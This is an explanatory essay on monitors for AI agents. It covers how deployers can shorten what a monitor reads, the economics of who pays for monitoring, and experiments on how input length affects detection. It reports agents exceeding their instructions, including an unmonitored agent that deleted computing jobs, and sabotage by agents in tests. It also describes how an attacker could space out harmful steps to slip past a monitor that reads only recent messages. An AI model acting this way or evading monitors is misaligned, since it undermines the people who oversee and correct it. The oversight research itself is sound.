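# Cost incentives for deployers to shorten what AI safety monitors read

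## What an AI monitor reads and who decides

An AI monitor is a system, usually an AI model itself, that reads what another AI system writes and does, and flags or blocks harmful behaviour. Much recent work on monitors concerns agents, which are language models that repeatedly call tools, such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line, and read the results before taking the next step. An agent can send an email or delete a file without a person approving it first, and the monitor checks the agent's behaviour in that person's place.

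A transcript is the full record of an agent's session, including the user's messages, the agent's messages and written reasoning, and the tool calls and their results. Providers usually charge for each token (a word or part of a word) that a model reads, so a long session costs more to monitor than a short one. The deployer, the organisation that runs the AI system for its own work or for its customers, often pays for monitoring and often also decides how much of the transcript the monitor gets. A deployer that does both can save money by giving the monitor less to read, and others who rely on the monitor (the model's developer, the users, perhaps a regulator) may never find out. This does not show that deployers actually shorten what their monitors read.

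The simplest monitor is a language model with a page of instructions. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on catching sabotage by agents, tells the model that it oversees an agent with access to tools such as email, files and banking. The model gets the user's task and the transcript so far, including the agent's messages, tool calls and results. It returns a suspicion score from 0 to 100, where 100 means certainty that the agent has done something the user did not ask for. The instructions also say that the transcript may be incomplete because the agent is still working. A transcript can also be incomplete because someone shortened it before the monitor received it.

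### Three choices that define a monitor

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor by what it receives, when it runs and how it scores. The transcript τ is a numbered sequence of messages. The view V(τ), or monitor input, is the part of τ that the monitor receives. The cadence C(τ), or checking schedule, is the set of message numbers at which it runs. The scoring function f turns the input at message t into a suspicion score σₜ, on a scale from 1 to 10 in the paper's tests. The monitor raises its first flag at the earliest t in C(τ) for which σₜ reaches a threshold θ. A lower θ catches more harm but raises more false alarms, so the right setting depends on how many false alarms the deployer's staff have time to check.

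One of their simulated transcripts illustrates the first two choices. Over 72 messages, a user leads an agent through a theft with small requests, mixed with unrelated harmless ones. At message 14 the agent drafts a phishing email to get passwords from a company's staff, and at message 25 it commits to sending it. It then collects the replies, logs in with the passwords and, at message 68, emails the stolen data out. A monitor that reads only the current message has to judge each of these steps without the others. Another monitor with the same model and threshold could read everything but run only after the session ends, when it could detect the whole theft but would be too late to prevent any of it.

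What a monitor reads and how often it runs also determine much of its cost, since whoever pays for the monitor pays for everything it reads each time it runs.

### Ways to shorten the input

The crudest method is truncation, which drops part of the transcript, usually the oldest or middle part, to fit a length limit. If a deployer keeps only the last seven messages of the theft just described, the monitor receives the email that sends the data out but not the email that obtained the passwords.

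A deployer can instead leave out a whole type of content, however short the session. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI developer Anthropic, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier (here a language model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) takes over approvals from the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company gives this classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but strips out the agent's own prose and all the tool results. Anthropic acknowledges that, as a result, if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the job's name in a query or made it up.

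Summarisation replaces the transcript with a shorter text that another model writes. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic applied it to a feature that lets its model carry out tasks on a computer, such as clicking buttons on websites. A model condensed each interaction, up to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a few hundred tokens. A second pass then summarised the summaries, typically all those from one user, and cited the interactions that a human reviewer should open. The first model still reads the full text, so the cost falls by less than the length does. The later stages depend on what the first one kept. Anthropic's own staff compared a sample of summaries with the originals and judged 98% of them complete enough.

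Sampling means monitoring only some sessions or steps. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) cites network security, where operators came to log perhaps one packet of data in a thousand. AI developers sample too. One of the monitors that Anthropic runs over its internal traffic covers 25% of the more consequential tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of other traffic that involves tools, and 0.02% of the rest, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's summary of Anthropic's own document. Developers can also choose what to monitor by rule instead of at random. Auto mode, for example, lets file reads, text searches and edits inside the user's project folder skip the classifier.

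In tiered monitoring, a cheap check screens all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to a more expensive monitor. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used this method to cut the computing overhead of one set of safety classifiers from 23% to about 1%. Cases that the cheap check misses never reach the expensive monitor. Tiering can also cut costs without shortening what a monitor reads. Both stages of auto mode's classifier read the same input, but the first outputs a single token and the second generates reasoning only if that token is "block", so most of the saving comes from generating less text.

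### Traffic coverage and input coverage

These methods leave two kinds of gaps, which need separate percentages. Traffic coverage is the share of sessions or model calls that reach a monitor. Input coverage is the share of a monitored session's content that the monitor reads.

A deployer with 1,000 sessions of 100,000 tokens each could run a monitor once on the last 10,000 tokens of every session. Traffic coverage would be 100% and input coverage 10%, and the deployer could truthfully announce that it monitors every session. If it instead picked 100 sessions at random and had the monitor read them in full, traffic coverage would fall to 10% and input coverage would rise to 100%. The monitor reads 10 million tokens under either plan. The first plan always misses an agent that does its damage early and behaves well at the end. The second leaves about nine in ten harmful sessions unread, but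 the deployer can use the 100 sessions the monitor reads to make a fair estimate of how common harm is.

Input coverage also depends on the type of content a monitor reads. Auto mode's classifier gets all the user's messages and none of the tool results, which a figure for tokens alone would not show. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's monitors differ in both how much they cover and what type of content they read. One monitor reads every output of a certain kind from common agent software, but not the prompts that led to those outputs. The monitor that covers a quarter of the consequential tool calls reads both prompt and output, so it would be hard to say which monitor is more thorough.

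### Whom the monitor serves and who pays

A principal is a party whose interests or instructions the monitor should serve. Most monitors have several, with different wishes.

The developer of a model wants to find misuse across all its customers, including patterns that no single session reveals. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a request to click a button on a website. The request could come from somebody testing the page or from a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and the developer has to compare many requests to tell which. It therefore needs a lot of input, kept for some time. A deployer is more concerned with its own operations. Srikumar and Nguyen imagine a bank whose agents verify the identities of new clients and pull their credit histories. The bank wants to prevent leaks and decisions it can't defend, but it also wants a low bill and few false alarms, because an expert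 has to check each alarm. Users want the agent to do what they asked and nothing more, and they may not want strangers reading their sessions. A regulator is responsible for people who are not developers, deployers or users. It wants assurance that oversight works, and it normally neither pays for the monitor nor configures it.

A deployer may want a monitor to read less for reasons other than cost. Some of Anthropic's customers chose terms under which the company keeps none of their data. Those terms conflict with Anthropic's current plan, reported by ai.rud.is, to retain data from its most capable models for 30 days because some attacks become visible only across many requests.

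Different parties may pay for a monitor, configure it and see its results. Auto mode is a good example because Anthropic has published the details. Anthropic writes the fixed part of the classifier's instructions and decides which content to strip from its input. The customer can say which systems it trusts, change the blocking rules and add exceptions, and an administrator can switch the mode off. Customers paid for the classifier's tokens until August 2026, when *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that Anthropic had stopped charging for them on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans and planned to do the same for business customers on other terms. On those four plans, a shorter classifier input now saves money for Anthropic, which also decides the input's length. This incentive does not rule out a longer input. According to the same post, after the safety firm Apollo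 Research tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, Anthropic gave it more information about the code repository it was protecting.

A developer that uses its own agents for its own work is also a deployer. Anthropic, for example, makes auto mode the default for all Claude Code use inside the company. A single organisation then makes the model, pays for the monitor, sets its input and reads its reports, with no customer to complain about a gap. In one incident described on ai.rud.is, Anthropic neither logged an employee's AI use nor covered it with its automated monitoring. An agent working for this employee started further agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive cluster, which people discovered because the jobs were missing.

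Outsiders usually need an invitation to see such arrangements. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the monitoring of advanced models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR describes its access to internal models and non-public information as unprecedented, which suggests that other outsiders see less.

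### Reasons for a cut other than cost

Srikumar and Nguyen claim that companies now decide what to monitor based on their engineering budgets rather than the risk of each deployment. They may well be right, but they give no figures on how companies decide, and companies also cut monitoring for several other reasons.

Delay is the motive most closely tied to cost. A monitor that must approve an action before it happens makes the agent wait. Anthropic gives this as a reason for letting routine edits skip the classifier, along with developers' ability to review and undo such edits later. Skipping a check saves both time and money, so outsiders can't easily tell which motive led a deployer to skip it.

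Length limits are another reason to shorten what a monitor reads. The models that Sumers and colleagues used could take in only one long interaction at a time, but hundreds of summaries fit into a single reading. The team also wanted to protect privacy by not having people browse traffic that no classifier had flagged. Sometimes the deployer has no access to the full record. Pramod and colleagues note that when one company's agent hands work to another company's agent, the first company's monitor cannot see what happens at the second company.

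Deployers may also shorten what a monitor reads to improve detection, the motive that least fits a cost-saving explanation. When Anthropic left the agent's prose and the tool results in the transcript, auto mode's classifier did worse on a small set of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic's explanation is that an agent's account of its actions can persuade a classifier that they are acceptable, and that a shorter transcript is easier to read. A version cut further, to tool calls alone, missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

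Some gaps in what monitors read are mistakes. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers did not run on its outside contractors' traffic, about 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. Someone who knew only that the classifiers had not read this traffic could easily have concluded that Anthropic was saving money.

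Showing that a deployer shortened a monitor's input to save money therefore takes more evidence than the cut itself. Such evidence could be an internal document that gives cost as the reason, or an input that shrinks when the deployer's bill rises and nothing else changes.

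## Economic theory of who pays for monitoring

A deployer's financial incentive to shorten a monitor's input depends on how much money the cut saves and how much of the damage the deployer would bear if the monitor then missed something. The saving can be calculated from a price list, but the deployer's share of the damage is harder to estimate. Economists have mostly studied such problems in schools, sales forces and corporate loans, so applying their results to AI monitors requires some care.

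### The cost of rereading

The cost of monitoring one transcript, according to Pramod and colleagues, is

Cost = κᵢₙ · Σ ℓ(V(τₜ)) + κₒᵤₜ · Nₛ · Σ ℓ(oₜ)

Both sums are over the messages t at which the monitor runs. ℓ(V(τₜ)) is the number of tokens it reads at message t, and ℓ(oₜ) is the number it writes, including the score and any reasoning. Nₛ is the number of times it scores the same message, since a deployer may want to average several scores. κᵢₙ and κₒᵤₜ are the prices of an input token and an output token, which differ about tenfold between cheap and expensive models.

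A monitor that reads only the newest message reads each token at most once. If a monitor instead rereads the whole transcript at every message, then over a session of N messages of m tokens each it reads m(1 + 2 + … + N) tokens, or mN(N + 1)/2. Its cost therefore grows roughly with the square of the session's length, so a session twice as long costs about four times as much to monitor.

The table gives the input cost for a session of 200 messages of 2,000 tokens each, at an illustrative price of $1 per million input tokens. A different price would change every cost in proportion.

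| What the monitor reads | Tokens read | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each message once | 0.4 million | $0.40 |
| The whole transcript so far, at every message | 40.2 million | $40.20 |
| The last 20,000 tokens, at every message | 3.91 million | $3.91 |
| The whole transcript so far, at every tenth message | 4.2 million | $4.20 |
| The whole transcript so far, at every message, with repeated text at a tenth of the price | 40.2 million | $4.38 |

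Truncating the monitor's input to the last 20,000 tokens saves about 90% of the cost of full rereading. Running the monitor at every tenth message saves nearly as much and drops no text, but the monitor may flag harm too late. Pramod and colleagues counted the messages between an agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. The median was 10 when a user had split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, and only 2 when somebody had planted a harmful instruction in a tool result (a prompt injection). A check at every tenth message would therefore often come after a prompt injection had succeeded. They also note that the cost gap between full rereading and cheaper designs is usually smaller than in the worst case, because real monitors don't run at every message and real messages vary in length.

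The last row of the table assumes caching, in which the provider stores its processing of text the model has already read and charges less when that text is sent again. The 400,000 new tokens cost $0.40 and the 39.8 million repeated ones cost $3.98. Truncation now saves 47 cents instead of $36.29, which is hardly worth the risk of missing something. This result depends heavily on the discount. If the provider charges a fraction d of the normal price for repeated text, full rereading costs $0.40 + $39.80 × d, which is $20.30 at half price. Full rereading costs as little as the truncated version only when d falls to about 9%.

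Caching does not entirely remove the motive to truncate. A cache generally works only when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one. A window that moves forward one message at a time begins differently each time and gets no discount, so truncation still costs $3.91 in this comparison. A deployer can get around this by letting the window grow to ten messages, cutting it back to the latest five, and repeating. With repeated text at a tenth of the price, this costs about $0.89. Even with caching, the cost of full rereading grows with the square of the session's length. In a session of 400 messages, full rereading with the discount costs $16.76 and the moving window without it costs $7.91, so truncation again saves a substantial amount.

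A deployer can also save money by not asking the monitor to reason step by step before it scores. In tests by Pramod and colleagues, this reasoning made the monitor's output 38 to 113 times as long. They measured the benefit by AUC, which shows how well the scores rank harmful transcripts above harmless ones (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). The reasoning raised AUC by 0.013 to 0.036 on one model and lowered it by 0.004 to 0.024 on another. A deployer that pays for such reasoning and shortens the input to save money would probably do better to cut the reasoning instead.

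Deployers can also save money by using a smaller model as the monitor, but the results are mixed. Monitors that read the whole transcript kept an AUC of at least 0.90 on split-up harmful tasks, even with a 2-billion-parameter model. On prompt injections, the AUC of the best of these monitors fell from 0.98 with a 27-billion-parameter model to 0.81 with the 2-billion-parameter model.

### A deployer that bears part of the loss

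A simple model shows how the saving interacts with the damage. It is an illustration, and its numbers come from no real deployment.

The deployer chooses the share q of the transcript that the monitor reads. Reading everything costs c. With probability p the agent does something harmful, which causes a loss L unless the monitor catches it. The monitor catches it with probability r(q), its recall. The deployer bears a share s of the loss and other people bear the rest. The deployer minimises

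c·q + s·p·L·(1 − r(q))

A deployer keeps adding text for the monitor to read until the next piece costs as much to read as it saves the deployer in expected losses, or c = s·p·L·r′(q), where s is the deployer's share of the benefit. If s = ½, the deployer pays for all of the reading but gets half of the benefit, so it stops too early from everyone else's point of view.

Suppose that r(q) = √q, so that reading a quarter of the transcript catches half of the harm, and that the expected loss pL is twice the cost of reading everything. The best choice is then q = s², so a deployer that bears the whole loss reads everything, and one that bears half reads a quarter.

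Suppose reading everything costs a deployer $40 and prevents a one-in-10,000 chance of an $800,000 loss, an expected loss of $80. The deployer would bear half of any loss. If it reads only a quarter, it spends $10 on reading and leaves an expected loss of $40, of which it bears $20. Its own cost falls from $40 to $30, but other people now expect to lose $20, so the total cost to everybody rises from $40 to $50.

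With these numbers, the people who bear the other half of the loss could pay the deployer between $10 and $20 to have the monitor read everything, and both sides would be better off. They would agree only if they could check what the monitor reads.

The model assumes that cost falls in proportion to the text removed, which isn't quite true of a monitor that rereads a moving window at every message. A window as long as a quarter of the finished session costs about 44% as much as full rereading, because early in the session it still covers everything so far. With this cost in the model, the deployer that bears half the loss does best with a window of about 7% of the session, while the deployer that bears the whole loss still reads everything.

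The recall curve matters at least as much. In the next table, the expected loss is still twice the cost of full reading and costs are proportional again, but the way recall rises with the amount read varies.

| Recall curve r(q) | Deployer bears the whole loss | Deployer bears half the loss |
|---|---|---|
| √q | Reads 100% | Reads 25% |
| q^¼ (a small part holds most of the evidence) | Reads 40% | Reads 16% |
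| 2q − q² | Reads 75% | Reads 50% |
| q (each part is equally useful) | Reads 100% | Is indifferent between 0% and 100% |

On the last curve, a deployer that bears slightly less than half the loss reads nothing. The deployer faces the same all-or-nothing choice if the monitor can recognise the harm only once it has nearly all the pieces, as with r(q) = q².

On two of the curves, even a deployer that bears the whole loss rightly leaves part of the transcript unread, because reading the rest would cost more than the harm it would reveal. Only the difference between the two columns comes from the deployer's ability to pass losses on to others.

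The model leaves out the cost of checking false alarms. The deployer has another reason to shorten the input if longer inputs produce more false alarms, but a reason to keep it long if the added context prevents them. The model also assumes that the deployer knows its own recall curve, which in practice the deployer would have to guess or pay to test.

### Rewards for what customers can measure

Customers and regulators can try to correct a deployer's choice by rewarding good monitoring, but they can reward only what they can observe. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studied this problem in employment contracts to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure output and reward it. A principal here pays for work, and an agent is the person or firm that does it, not an AI.

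Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test results. Critics of the idea expected teachers to spend more time on the basic skills in the tests and less on curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing, which the tests don't cover. In the model the agent divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. The best bonus for the measured task is proportional to

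B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are what the principal gains from slightly more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is positive when effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly for the agent, and C₂₂ is the rate at which the marginal cost of the unmeasured task rises. The bonus should be smaller when the tasks compete more or the unmeasured task is more valuable, and it can even be negative. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a building contractor whose work is worthless without some quality that nobody can measure. They prove that the best contract then contains no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

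In AI monitoring, the agent in this sense is the deployer, or a firm it hires to run the monitor. Customers can easily ask what share of sessions the deployer monitors and how long the checks take. They less often learn how much of each session the monitor reads. With a fixed budget, monitoring more sessions leaves fewer tokens for each one, so covering more sessions competes with reading each one thoroughly. The theory predicts that if customers reward a deployer for monitoring every session, its monitor will read each session less thoroughly.

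I think this part of the theory fits well.

The comparison with teaching explains less well why the second task goes unmeasured. Nobody has a good measure of curiosity, but a deployer can use a few lines of code to count the tokens its monitor reads. Customers could ask for that count instead of weakening the reward. Recall on real traffic is much harder to measure, because nobody has a list of the harms the monitor missed. A deployer that had to report its input coverage might keep the input long and switch to a cheaper, less capable model.

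The fixed wage doesn't transfer easily either. It works in the paper because people willingly do some work without a bonus. A deployer that bears none of the loss has no such willingness, so it would read nothing unless someone required it to.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a principal who can't measure performance can restrict the agent's competing activities instead of rewarding the work. A rule requiring the monitor to read a minimum portion of each session would be such a restriction. They also find that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. For an AI company, this would mean keeping the monitoring budget away from the team judged on cost and speed.

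### Several principals with different interests

Employers in that paper act alone, whereas a monitor usually serves several parties. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) extends the theory to an agent whose decisions affect several principals. One of its examples is a firm that pays taxes to both state and federal governments, each with its own aims. The principals can't see what the agent does, but they all see the outcome. Each independently offers payments that depend on it, and the agent responds to the total.

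They prove that the principals together induce whatever action the agent takes at the lowest possible cost. Any principal can cancel out the others' offers within its own and put forward a new total, so if a cheaper total would lead to the same action, some principal would already have switched to it. But the principals may not induce the best action for them as a group, so acting separately will generally give them a worse result than cooperating would, unless they could have obtained the ideal action at the ideal cost by cooperating.

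In monitoring, the agent is again the deployer, which sets the monitor's input, and the principals are the developer, the users and perhaps a regulator. Under the theory, the principals would not overpay for however much the monitor read, but it would probably read the wrong amount. Even this is too optimistic, because in the model every principal can offer payments and see the result. In practice, most users have no way to pay for more monitoring, a regulator normally pays for none, and some harms that a monitor misses never become visible to any of the principals.

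*Reform for Sale* (Lefebvre and Martimort, 2023), a later paper, studies a case closer to this one, in which interest groups lobby a policy-maker. Efficient outcomes in the model require the policy-maker to pay groups that a reform hurts. If payments can go only from the groups to the policy-maker, the outcome is inefficient, and groups that want the same thing rely on each other to pay. Users who all want a thorough monitor are in a similar position, because each would benefit if the others paid for it.

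*Incentives in Common Agency* addresses both difficulties together by studying an agent who has several tasks and several principals who disagree about them. It proposes a contingent monitoring scheme that can ease both difficulties, provided the agent's risk aversion falls fast enough as he gets richer. It is hard to say what that condition would mean for a company's monitoring budget.

### Principals who rely on each other's monitoring

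In some deployments more than one party monitors the same sessions. For example, a developer may run its own classifiers on traffic that the deployer also monitors. *Monitoring a Common Agent* (Khalil, Martimort and Parigi 2005; journal version 2007) studies two financiers who fund the same entrepreneur. Only the entrepreneur knows the project's profit, and he can keep some of it for himself, so each financier spends money to verify it. If their efforts are p₁ and p₂, each between 0 and 1, together they verify a share p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂ of the profit. Two efforts of 0.5 verify 75% rather than 100%, because the financiers partly duplicate each other's work. They split whatever they recover.

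The amount of monitoring depends on what the financiers can see of each other:

- If they act as one, they monitor until the marginal cost equals (1 − F(θ))/f(θ), where θ is the profit, f its probability density and F the probability of a profit no higher than θ. The term 1 − F(θ) is there because checking low reported profits more closely discourages everyone with a higher profit from understating it.
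- If they share one monitor and its cost but each negotiates repayments separately, they go on until the marginal cost is twice as high. Each financier pays only half the cost of additional monitoring, so they buy too much of it.
- If each monitors separately and can't see the other's effort, they monitor less than they would with a shared monitor, and above a certain profit they stop monitoring altogether. In some equilibria they monitor less than a single financier would. Many equilibria are possible, and in the low ones each financier does little because it expects the other to do little.

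In the AI version, the developer and the deployer are the financiers, and the monitored AI agent is the entrepreneur. A deployer might shorten its monitor's input because it assumes that the developer's classifiers will catch anything serious, while the developer assumes that the deployer knows its own business best and watches it closely. Free-riding requires only that the two share the benefit of monitoring and can't see each other's effort, and both conditions are plausible here. If each could verify what the other's monitors read, they would rely less on these assumptions.

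In a footnote, Khalil and colleagues consider monitors whose efforts reinforce each other instead of overlapping, and expect even less monitoring in equilibrium. This suggests that the problem would remain even if the two monitors complemented each other, for example because the developer sees patterns across many customers and the deployer knows what its own agents should be doing.

Their finding of too much monitoring under a shared monitor should not be carried over to AI monitoring. It depends on repayment contracts that have no counterpart there, and on what counts as too much. Their model fixes the project's profit, so monitoring only moves money from the entrepreneur to the financiers, at a cost, and total welfare is highest when the financiers monitor least. An AI monitor that stops an agent from leaking medical records prevents a loss. Also, where the deployer is the only party that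 monitors, nobody is free-riding on another party's monitoring, and the loss-sharing model fits better.

### The case against a cost incentive

The incentive to read too little disappears if the deployer bears the whole loss, which liability could bring about. If courts make deployers pay for all the harm their agents do, s equals 1, and the deployer in the model reads as much as everybody together would want. Fines can have the same effect. In the example above, the deployer escapes $400,000 of each $800,000 loss. If a regulator discovers one missed harm in ten, a fine of $4 million for each discovery offsets that amount on average. But a company with $1 million in assets can't pay such a fine, so it would work mainly on large deployers.

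Losing its reputation can penalize a deployer even without a court or a regulator. A bank whose agent leaks client records may lose more from clients leaving than the clients lose from the leak. Then s is greater than 1, and the bank would want its monitor to read more than is efficient. But reputation protects outsiders only if they learn about the harm and connect it with the deployer. Some of the harm that a monitor misses will never be traced, so the deployer will lose no customers over it.

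A company that uses agents for its own work often bears the loss directly when one causes damage. When an unmonitored agent at Anthropic deleted computing jobs, as the previous section described, the jobs belonged to Anthropic. Anthropic would bear a smaller share of the loss if one of its agents damaged somebody else's systems.

Cheaper reading can remove the incentive to shorten what monitors read, even when the deployer bears little of the loss. With caching, full rereading in the earlier example costs $4.38 instead of about $40. If the expected loss is still $80 and recall still follows √q, a deployer reads everything as long as it bears at least 11% of the loss. Falling token prices also weaken the incentive, but longer sessions strengthen it. If sessions double in length while the price per token halves, full rereading costs about twice as much as before.

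Some shortening is efficient. Pramod and colleagues cite earlier work in which monitors often did better when they saw less, and if that is so, even a deployer that bears the full loss would cut the input. Even when shortening lowers recall, it can free money for monitoring more sessions. Take a deployer with 1,000 sessions like the one in the first table and a budget of $4,020. It can reread 100 sessions in full at every message, or give the monitor the last 20,000 tokens in all 1,000 sessions and have $110 left over. Suppose full rereading catches 90% of harmful sessions and the short window catches 60%. The first plan catches about 9% of all harmful sessions and the second catches 60%, and the second would still catch more if the short window caught only 10%.

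This is a strong argument for shortening when the budget is fixed, but the deployer usually sets the budget, and a deployer that bears half the loss will tend to set it too low. The comparison also assumes that attackers don't adapt. An attacker who learns that the monitor reads only the last ten messages can put eleven harmless ones between any two steps of a theft, and the short window's recall on that attack may drop to almost zero. If the deployer instead picks 100 sessions at random and reads them in full, the attacker has a one-in-ten chance of having his whole session read, however he arranges his messages.

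## Experiments on monitors that read more or less

The model in the previous section assumes that a monitor catches more harm when it reads more of a transcript. Experiments only partly support this. Some monitors did worse when they had more harmless text to read, and some did better when another AI model picked out passages for them. Whether shortening a transcript hurts detection depends on what is removed and how well the monitor handles the rest.

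### Very long transcripts

Coding agents' transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, but the collections researchers use to test monitors rarely contain transcripts longer than 100,000. In the preprint *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger examined how much this difference matters, using two kinds of test transcript. For the first, they added a harmful command to one of the tool calls in a harmless session of the coding agent Claude Code. The command either sent some of the user's data to an outside address or downloaded and ran a script. For the second, they joined harmless Claude Code transcripts to one from the test collection MonitorBench, in which an agent maliciously disables a firewall. The harmful part stayed the same, so any change in detection had to come from the added text.

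The monitors were Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with instructions similar to those Anthropic uses to check transcripts after the fact. They missed the dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came before the firewall transcript than when they read the original. Obvious attacks also became harder to find, and no monitor caught all of the inserted commands in the longer transcripts.

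Martin and Roger adjusted each monitor's instructions until it flagged fewer than 2% of harmless transcripts, but they did not measure the false positive rate more precisely than that. Their comparisons of the same model at different lengths are therefore more reliable than a ranking of the three models.

In all these tests, the harmful action was in the monitor's input. A monitor with 100% input coverage may still make poor use of what it receives. This weakness isn't specific to monitoring. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) found that language models became less reliable with longer inputs, even on deliberately simple tasks such as copying out a series of repeated words.

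### Position, frequency and reminders

Detection also depended on where the harm was in the transcript, and was worst when it was in the middle. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the firewall attack and 100,000 after it, a monitor that didn't reason before answering caught only 5% of attacks. Opus 4.6's detection rate fell much less when it could reason at length. More reasoning usually helped, although it didn't help GPT-5.4 on the firewall transcripts with text before the attack.

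For sessions of several hundred thousand tokens, then, the previous section's advice to cut a monitor's reasoning before its input probably doesn't hold.

Martin and Roger also ran the monitor at many points in a session, each time on everything up to that point. More frequent checks improved detection because one of them came soon after the harmful action. But the cost of rereading everything at each check grows roughly with the square of the session's length, so a deployer would pay a lot for the improvement.

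Reminders are much cheaper. Martin and Roger inserted a note after each tool call telling the monitor to look for malicious actions. This helped with the obvious commands, but not with the firewall attacks when they had 300,000 harmless tokens on either side. Training helped even less reliably. After they trained GPT-4.1 on genuine transcripts with short harmful commands inserted, it was much better at finding very similar commands but showed no statistically significant gain on the firewall attacks. Training it to apply spending-approval rules to made-up company records helped slightly with the commands but made it worse on the firewall attacks.

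### Sessions of 2 to 64 turns

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) studied a harm that a single transcript can't reveal. For example, when a customer asks for her delivery address, a service's assistant might give her another customer's address instead. This leaks private data, but the transcript looks the same as if the address were hers. To detect the leak, the monitor needs a second run of the same request with the other customer's data changed. If the answer also changes, it came from that customer's data.

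Xu measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks that a monitor blocks and the share of clean sessions that it approves. Monitors averaged 90.0% when they had both runs and an explicit rule for comparing them, and 65.8% when they had both runs but no rule. With a single run, they were at chance, which is 50%.

Xu then placed the exchange in the middle of agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns, full of unrelated tool calls and results, and gave these to seven models. Given both runs and the rule, five of the models did about as well on long sessions as on short ones, or improved by up to 9 points. The other two, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, lost up to 39 points, going from nearly perfect on short sessions to barely better than chance on long ones. Nobody could have predicted this from their short-session scores. The average over all seven models fell smoothly with length, although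 no single model's score did.

Most monitors read one transcript instead of comparing two, so the 39-point figure may not apply to them. But two monitors that score the same on short sessions can evidently score very differently on long ones.

### A limit on what any monitor can detect

Xu uses a classical result from statistics to set an upper limit on the balanced accuracy of any monitor:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ · TV(P₀, P₁)

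P₀ is the probability distribution of the monitor's input in harmless sessions, and P₁ is its distribution in harmful ones. TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

The formula also applies to shortened transcripts. Suppose every harmful session contains one revealing passage that no harmless session contains, and truncation removes it from 70% of the harmful sessions, leaving them indistinguishable from harmless ones. TV is then 0.3, and no monitor can exceed 65% accuracy, however capable the model. Shortening a transcript cannot raise the limit, because a monitor with the full text could ignore whatever the cut would remove.

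Real monitors often score far below the limit, though. In one of Xu's tests, the leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood type when the customer had asked for her address. TV was 1 in this test, and a 20-line program scored 100%, but nine language models averaged only 60.9%. When Xu told seven of them to check whether the value was of the right kind, their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%.

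A shorter input can improve detection, but only if the monitor gains more from using the remaining evidence better than it loses from the lower limit on what it can detect.

### Quoting the relevant passages

In *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?*, Arike, Moreno and colleagues (2026) compared monitors that read different parts of the same transcripts: only the agent's actions, only its written reasoning, or both. The agent had a main task and, in the harmful runs, a hidden side task. The tasks came from three test environments: SHADE-Arena (long sessions of a personal assistant), MLE-Sabotage (machine-learning engineering) and BigCodeBench-Sabotage (single programming problems).

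Another design, extract-and-evaluate, split the work between two models. The first read the reasoning and the actions and picked out suspicious excerpts. The second saw only those excerpts and a description of the main task, and gave a suspicion score.

Extract-and-evaluate did best in seven of the eight combinations of monitor and environment. The exception was SHADE-Arena with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the monitor, where giving the monitor all the reasoning and actions worked best. Extract-and-evaluate had its largest gain in BigCodeBench-Sabotage with GPT-4.1-mini as the monitor, where it caught 16.8 percentage points more of the sabotage than the next-best method at a 1% false positive rate.

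Arike and colleagues read transcripts to find out why. The agents often wrote openly about their side tasks, sometimes quoting them word for word. This led the monitor to treat these tasks as the user's requests, even though its input also included the user's full instructions. A model that received only a few excerpts detected the mismatch between the tasks and the instructions more often. As the first section described, Anthropic gives a similar reason for removing the agent's prose from the input of its auto mode classifier.

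But the monitors that read only actions, the closest equivalent to Anthropic's choice, did worst in five of the eight combinations and best in none. The results may differ because Anthropic tested real cases in which agents had overstepped their instructions, whereas the agents in these experiments had orders to commit sabotage and often wrote about it in their reasoning. If so, a deployer can't tell which type of content to drop without knowing which kind of harm it faces.

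Extract-and-evaluate also fails if the first model picks the wrong excerpts. In SHADE-Arena, it often treated the side task as harmless and left out the most suspicious passages, and the second model couldn't recover them. Arike and colleagues say they are not yet ready to recommend the method for practical use. Their results are robust only for tasks of about 1,000 to 40,000 tokens.

The first model still reads everything, so the method doesn't reduce the amount of reading, but it could save money if a cheap model extracted the excerpts and an expensive one evaluated them. When Arike and colleagues used the larger GPT-4.1 for the second step, the gain on BigCodeBench-Sabotage grew to 31.5 points, at a modest extra cost because the excerpts were short. That gain is relative to monitors that used the smaller model for both steps. A deployer choosing between this pair and a large model that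 reads everything would need to compare those two directly.

### Ledgers and compressed references

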